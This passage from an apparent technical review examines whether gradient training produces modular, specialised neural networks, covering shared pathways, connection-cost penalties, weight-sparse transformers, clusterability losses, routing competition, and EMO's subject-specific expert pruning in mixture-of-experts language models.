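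The advantage of sharing depends on how many of the possible routes the network trains on. When it trained on only a few, the shared solution didn't reliably dominate, and the network failed on routes it had never seen. Once it trained on about 40% of them, the shared solution dominated and the network could also handle the rest. Saxe and colleagues found about the same threshold when they built the routes from transformed images of digits and everyday objects.

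The size of the starting weights also mattered. Networks with small starting weights learned shared representations, while those with large ones kept separate, random representations for each input group. Both types of network reached almost no error on the routes in the training data. This comes close to the precise claim about SGD, because both solutions fit equally well and the course of training determines which one appears.

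But the bias here is towards sharing. If many tasks use one hidden pathway, ablating it damages them all, so the network has no separate module for each task. It does keep separate weights for each input and output group, and an engineer might reasonably call the shared pathway between them a module. This bias discourages duplicating the same computation, but it gives no general reason for unrelated computations to separate.

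Saxe and colleagues' theory also specifies in advance which pathways are open for each input, while an ordinary network has to learn any such switching. This may be why the feedforward network that Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trained to add two pairs of numbers learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing it.

### When gradient descent links what should be separate

Sharing can also be harmful. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) study tasks with one part that follows a general rule and another that requires memorising individual cases. A simple version has eight objects, one for each combination of three two-valued features, such as size (large or small), shape (square or round) and colour (red or blue). The network receives each object's features and a unique label for the object. It must produce some outputs that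 depend only on the features and others that are unique to each object.

A network that used only the features to produce the rule-based outputs could learn those outputs from four randomly chosen objects 91% of the time, because there are only three features. A network has to see all eight objects to learn the memorised outputs.

Jarvis and colleagues solved the training equations for linear networks with small starting weights. Gradient descent learns such a network's mapping as a set of independent patterns, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The pattern that produces the rule-based outputs always includes the objects' labels as well as their features, since both predict the answer on the training data. For $n$ features and $k$ copies of a label of strength $r$, the equations imply that the labels supply a share

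$$\frac{k r^2}{k r^2+2^{n}}$$

of the rule-based answer. With three features and three copies of a label of strength 1, as in one of their simulations, the share is $3/11$, or 27%. A new object would arrive with an unfamiliar label, and that part of the answer would be missing.

This holds for every such task they consider, so gradient descent never finds the separate solution by itself in this setting. Giving the two kinds of output their own hidden neurons helped only partly, because the labels still influenced the rule-based outputs. The network learned the rule in isolation only when the architecture perfectly separated both the inputs and the outputs.

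The researchers tested the idea on a nonlinear image classifier that saw three handwritten digits side by side. It had to name each digit and identify the whole number from 0 to 999. In an ordinary network, the error on the separate digits could not finish falling until the error on the whole number had also fallen, and the network performed poorly on new images. When they split the network into two halves, one for each kind of answer, the half that named digits made almost no errors on new images.

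The theorem covers linear networks trained on the full dataset, so it leaves out nonlinear neurons and batch noise. Leaving out nonlinear neurons is a serious gap because Qian and colleagues found that they can be essential for modules. The classifier experiment shows that tasks also interfere with each other in nonlinear networks, but it does not show that SGD can never separate them.

### Fractured and entangled representations

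Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that SGD tends to produce badly organised networks even when their output is perfect. They call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled if unrelated concepts influence each other.

Their evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they found interesting and the site mutated the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues then used SGD to train other networks to draw the same final images, among them a skull. The pictures looked almost the same, but the networks were organised differently. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open or close the skull's mouth, whereas changing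 single weights in the SGD network mostly distorted the picture in no clearly meaningful way.

This comparison holds the output constant, so it tests the precise claim more directly than most. But the two sets of networks differed in more than the search method. The evolved networks reached the skull through a long series of other images that people selected, whereas the SGD networks were trained only on the finished picture. Training on that picture alone does not reward a network for representing the mouth as a separate part that can move. A fairer test would train SGD networks on the same series of images, in the same order.

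It is also uncertain how far the result extends to large models, which train on vast numbers of related examples. The same grammar appears in millions of different training sentences, so a shared representation could be useful for many of them. Han and colleagues' double dissociations show that large models partly separate some broad domains, but a model can separate language from arithmetic and still have fractured representations within each.

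Fracture and modularity can even occur together. The network that learned addition twice had two separate modules for one concept.

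## Which training conditions produce specialisation?

Several pressures can make a network divide its work: goals that change during training, a penalty on connections, competition between groups of neurons, and rules that send each text to a small set of experts. Activity-dependent noise can too, and it produced four modules in Qian and colleagues' network. Penalising the links between groups separates their connections, but the groups may still do the same work. The largest test used a mixture-of-experts language model. After a change to its routing during training, researchers could keep an eighth of its experts for one subject and lose only about three percentage points of accuracy.

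### Goals that change but share subproblems

Biological networks tend to be modular, while networks evolved on a computer for one fixed task usually aren't. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon suggested that changing goals could explain the difference. In one experiment, small neural networks received eight pixels as input, four on each side. One goal was to detect whether both sides contained certain patterns, and the other was to detect whether either side did. Evolution produced non-modular networks when the goal was fixed, but when the goal kept switching, it produced networks with a module for each side and a small part that combined their outputs.

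Both goals need the same two pattern detectors, so after a switch a modular network only has to change how it combines them. If the combining part has 10 of the network's 100 weights, evolution has to search over 10 weights instead of 100. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a later model, simple enough to solve exactly, to describe how such goals can produce modules and speed up evolution.

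The neural-network result has been hard to repeat. In *Selection Theorems*, a series of online posts, Callum McDougall and colleagues (2022) got non-modular networks with both fixed and changing goals, across a range of mutation rates and population sizes, though they did not copy the original selection method exactly. They suggest that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a non-modular network that handles that one switch well. Drawing a new goal each time, built from the same subproblems, would remove this advantage.

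Whether modular goals produce modular structure also depends on the kind of mutation. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, they do if mutations multiply a connection's strength by a random number, but not if mutations add a random number to it. Multiplication changes a connection close to zero very little, so the connection tends to stay there. Gradient descent adds to weights, although its steps can also shrink as the weights do, as in the collapse that Chen and colleagues describe. Evolutionary results are therefore a poor guide to what gradient training will do.

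One reader of the posts tried changing goals with gradient training. The reader trained some networks to predict $x+y$ from two handwritten digits, $x$ and $y$, and others to predict $ax+by$, where $a$ and $b$ kept changing. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much each network's activity changed, relative to the overall size of the activity. In a network with a separate part for each digit, much of the activity should stay the same. The change averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the changing ones, over roughly four runs each. The difference is modest, the measure was improvised, and some of the networks with changing goals learned nothing.

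Ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on language models to develop specialised parts. Each batch mixes many kinds of text, so the training goal never changes in a way that requires only one part of the network to adapt.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. They evolved networks on the same eight-pixel task for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs in each of two conditions. In one condition, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, usually the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

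| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity ($Q$) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used only networks that already solved the original task perfectly. The connection cost therefore led to networks that adapted faster, although they had never been selected for adaptability.

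They also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, including many that were not modular, so selecting for accuracy alone did not favour modularity. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, however, lower cost went with higher modularity, so selecting for low cost as well favoured modular networks over others that were equally accurate.

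A higher $Q$ doesn't always mean that a network has divided its task, because the connection cost also raised $Q$, though by less, on a task that needed information from all eight pixels together. Clune and colleagues also tested changing goals and found that frequent changes could raise modularity about as much as the connection cost did. This supports Kashtan and Alon's result, although McDougall and colleagues tried to repeat it and failed.

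Liu, Gan and Tegmark applied the idea to gradient descent in 2023 with brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty for long connections. This produced visible modules in small networks. Length may be important, since a plain L1 penalty, which ignores it, did not make Filan and colleagues' digit classifiers modular.

### Transformers with very few connections

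Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a much stricter limit to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

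They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activity. At the same task accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so these parts were necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

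One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Some components also respond to other things in ordinary code. A small circuit can therefore share parts with other circuits, so small circuits alone don't show that a model has separate modules.

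*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights also have an identifiable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But they could not easily go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits understandable. They describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models.

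Sparsity may change where a model performs a computation more than the method it uses. One sparse model determined how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method but without such a compact circuit.

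### Penalties on links between groups

A more direct approach is to choose the groups in advance and penalise the weights between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the inputs and outputs of each weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and define its clusterability as

$$C = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

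$C$ would be about $1/k$ if all weights were the same size, and 1 if no weights joined different clusters. Training minimises the usual loss minus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure towards clustering.

They first checked whether ordinary networks already had such clusters. A small image classifier scored only about 0.6 with two clusters, even when an algorithm searched for the best grouping, and chance would give 0.5. Pythia-70M, a small language model, also scored close to chance until they fine-tuned it with the new term.

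| Clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After two passes of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Clustering the weights of an ordinary trained model therefore did not reveal modules, but a short period of training could create them. These modules are less separate than the high scores suggest, because squaring the weights makes small ones count for very little. With four clusters, three times as many weights run between clusters as within them. If every weight between clusters were 11% as large as every weight within them, $C$ would be 0.966, but about a quarter of the total connection strength would run between clusters.

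It is less certain that the clusters have different functions. In the image classifier, some clusters were necessary and sufficient for recognising a particular class, such as trucks or deer. Golechha and colleagues also found that the circuits in an ordinary version needed 61% more weights on average. But they did not report the same class-by-class test for groups of neurons in the ordinary version, and those groups might also favour some classes by chance.

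Their result for GPT-2-small points towards redundancy. They kept one of four clusters active at a time and counted how many failed to give the right answer alone. For many texts, only one failed, so each of the other three was enough alone. No single cluster was enough in about 30% of cases in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered one. Either the clusters had learned overlapping work or the rest of the model could answer without them. Switching off all four together would distinguish these possibilities.

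*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) reports that a clusterability penalty lowered accuracy on harder image sets and did not make the modules specialise by subject.

### How separate do the parts have to be?

Béna and Goodman (2021) measured how much separation was enough for specialisation in a simple case. Their paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, is an early version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built a network from two groups of 100 neurons. Each group had dense internal connections, and a chosen fraction $p$ of the 10,000 possible connections ran in each direction between the groups. Each group received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the second digit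 otherwise.

This task makes specialisation easy. Each group can recognise its own digit and tell the other only whether it is odd or even, which takes a single bit. The network's structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which ranges from 0 when all connections are present to almost 0.5 when there is only one in each direction.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output layer to see which digit each group could identify, searched for the weights needed to recognise each digit, and checked whether a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's digit changed. On the narrow-output and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, with fewer than about 100 connections in each direction. On the weight measure, it began at a lower $Q$ but stayed low until $Q$ was about 0.4. At $Q=0.35$,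 which leaves about 1,760 connections in each direction, there was little or no specialisation.

With that many connections, both groups can use both digits, and nothing in the training discourages this, even though the task has two separable parts.

### Competition for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun left the weights free and restricted which neurons could act on each input. They divided some layers of an image classifier into modules and, for each image, kept only the module with the strongest activity. A softmax function turns the strengths into probabilities $q_k(x)$ that add up to 1. The extra loss is

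$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big) - H(\bar q),$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $\bar q$ is the average of their probabilities, and the entropy $H$ is highest when all modules are equally likely. Lowering the first term makes each image strongly favour one module. Raising $H(\bar q)$ spreads the images over all the modules, so that one module can't take everything.

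The routing loss does not use the image labels, yet the network came to use each module more for some categories, such as dogs or vehicles, than for others. On a set of 100 image classes, related classes shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of the ordinary network's.

Competition alone was not enough to make the modules independent. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun used the same extra loss but left every module active during training. The modules still preferred different inputs, but they had learned to rely on each other and did not work well alone. A module's preference for certain inputs is therefore weak evidence that an engineer could keep it and delete the rest.

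### What experts in ordinary models specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models apply similar competition on a much larger scale. (MoEfication found groups that behave like experts inside ordinary MLP sublayers, but here the division exists from the start.) The router gives every expert $i$ a probability $p_i$ for each token, and the output of the sublayer is

$$\sum_{i\in \mathcal{K}} p_i\,E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x),$$

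where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of the few experts with the highest probabilities and $E_{\text{shared}}$ is an expert that some models run for every token.

Without further pressure, a few experts may receive most of the tokens, learn faster and so attract even more. Most developers add a load-balancing loss to prevent this. For $n$ experts it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,P_i,$$

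where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is its average probability. If four experts share the tokens and probabilities equally, with one expert per token, the loss is $4\times4\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=1$. If one expert receives everything with probability 1, it is 4.

Load balancing keeps all the experts in use, but it doesn't determine what each one is for. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens that the router in an ordinary model treated alike, and found that the groups matched types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Earlier studies they cite found similar patterns, though one attributes apparent specialisation mostly to the geometry of the model's internal vectors.

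This kind of specialisation is of little use to an engineer who wants a smaller model for one subject. A mathematics text also contains prepositions, names and punctuation, so its tokens use experts throughout the model.

### A shared pool of experts for each document

Wang and colleagues trained a language model, EMO, so that its experts would group by subject, without giving it subject labels. Most documents stay on one subject, so the researchers required all the tokens in a document to choose from the same limited pool of experts.

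The router first averages each expert's probability over the document's $T$ tokens. The pool $\mathcal{D}$ then consists of the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top } d \text{ experts by } \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(i).$$

The model sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities, and chooses each token's experts as usual. Suppose a document has two tokens, the model has four experts, and each token uses one expert.

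| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

An ordinary router would send the first token to expert 1 and the second to expert 2. If the pool contains only expert 3, both tokens go there. Training then improves expert 3 on every type of word in that document.

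Load balancing can work against this rule. Developers often calculate the balance over a small group of documents, which pushes each document's tokens to spread over many experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over a much larger set, so different documents could use different experts while overall use stayed even. They also chose a random pool size for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size did worse at other sizes.

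EMO has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each MLP sublayer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and uses eight per token. Wang and colleagues trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion, and trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same data. The complete EMO model scored 42.8% on MMLU, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary one. EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the four other sets of tests, so the pool rule slightly reduced performance on those tests.

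The difference appeared when they kept only the experts most relevant to one subject. For each subject, they ran the model on sample questions, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability and removed the lowest-ranked. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about one percentage point and the ordinary model about 10. With 12.5% left, the losses were about three and 15 points. On MMLU, a 15-point loss leaves the ordinary model with a score of about 27%, barely above guessing.

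EMO's losses are larger when measured as a share of its accuracy above guessing. The table gives its MMLU scores without retraining and the share of that accuracy that remains. The last column is for an ordinary model trained with the pool rule only in the final phase.

| Experts kept | EMO | EMO's accuracy above guessing that remains | Pool rule in the final phase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 100% | 42.3% |
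| 32 | 41.4% | 92% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 84% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 62% | 32.1% |

Applying the rule late, for only 5% as much training as the model had already had, gave more than half of the benefit at 16 and 32 experts. An ordinary model's division of work can therefore still change when pretraining is nearly finished.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, EMO scored 12.2% with 16 experts and 12.0% with all of them. The complete model fails most of these problems, so this result can't show whether a more capable model would keep its ability to reason at length with fewer experts.

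### Are EMO's experts really specialised?

Wang and colleagues tested whether EMO, which had often worked with small pools during training, had simply learned to tolerate missing experts, as networks trained with dropout tolerate missing neurons. When they kept random experts instead of relevant ones, performance fell quickly towards guessing, so it matters which experts remain. The method used to select them mattered much less. EASY-EP, a method that needs more computation, helped the ordinary model when many experts remained, but the model's scores still fell sharply as the number shrank.

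The choice of experts also varied more by subject in EMO than in the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues compared 24 kinds of web page by how much the router used each expert for them. In the ordinary model, most pairs of page types had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical use. In EMO, similarity was below 0.4, especially in later layers. The pool rule partly forces this pattern, so the removal experiment is better evidence that the experts do different work.

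In versions trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's selected experts generally matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. They did worse than those models on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated topics. One would expect this if EMO's abilities are spread over different groups of experts and no small group covers them all.

These tests show that a small group of experts is nearly enough for one subject, but they don't show that the group is necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts to block unwanted abilities, but they did not test this or look for a double dissociation between subjects.

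Finding modules under a training pressure doesn't prove that they are absent without it, because the pressure might only strengthen an existing division. The comparison with the ordinary model is stronger evidence, because that model had the same architecture and data but its experts could not be separated by subject in the same way. Ordinary training did not produce this kind of module, though it may have produced others. Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains side by side in the same layers, and keeping or removing whole experts would not reveal a similar division inside them.

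Specialisation also seems to depend on which unit of text has to use the same experts. The training of ModuleFormer, an earlier mixture of experts, rewards a close statistical link between individual tokens and experts. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, their version did no better than an ordinary model and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts. A token such as "the" appears in texts on every subject, so this link can produce experts that specialise in types of word rather than subjects. EMO instead makes the tokens of a whole document share experts, and a document usually has a subject.

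### Pruning experts for one subject or for general use

An engineer who prunes a model for use on one subject keeps the experts used for texts on that subject and accepts worse performance on others. To make a smaller general model, the engineer instead has to find experts that contribute little to any subject, or whose work other experts can do.

Specialisation makes subject-specific pruning easier and general pruning harder. Suppose a model has eight experts and covers four subjects. If each subject needs its own two experts, an engineer can delete six and keep one subject intact, but deleting any expert harms at least one subject. If the experts are instead interchangeable and each subject needs any four of them, the engineer can delete four without harming any subject, but can't delete more even to keep just one subject.

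EMO is closer to the specialised case, though its subjects share some experts. An engineer could remove 112 of its 128 experts for a mathematics tutor and a different set of 112 for a history tutor. Neither result would show that a general assistant could work without the removed experts.
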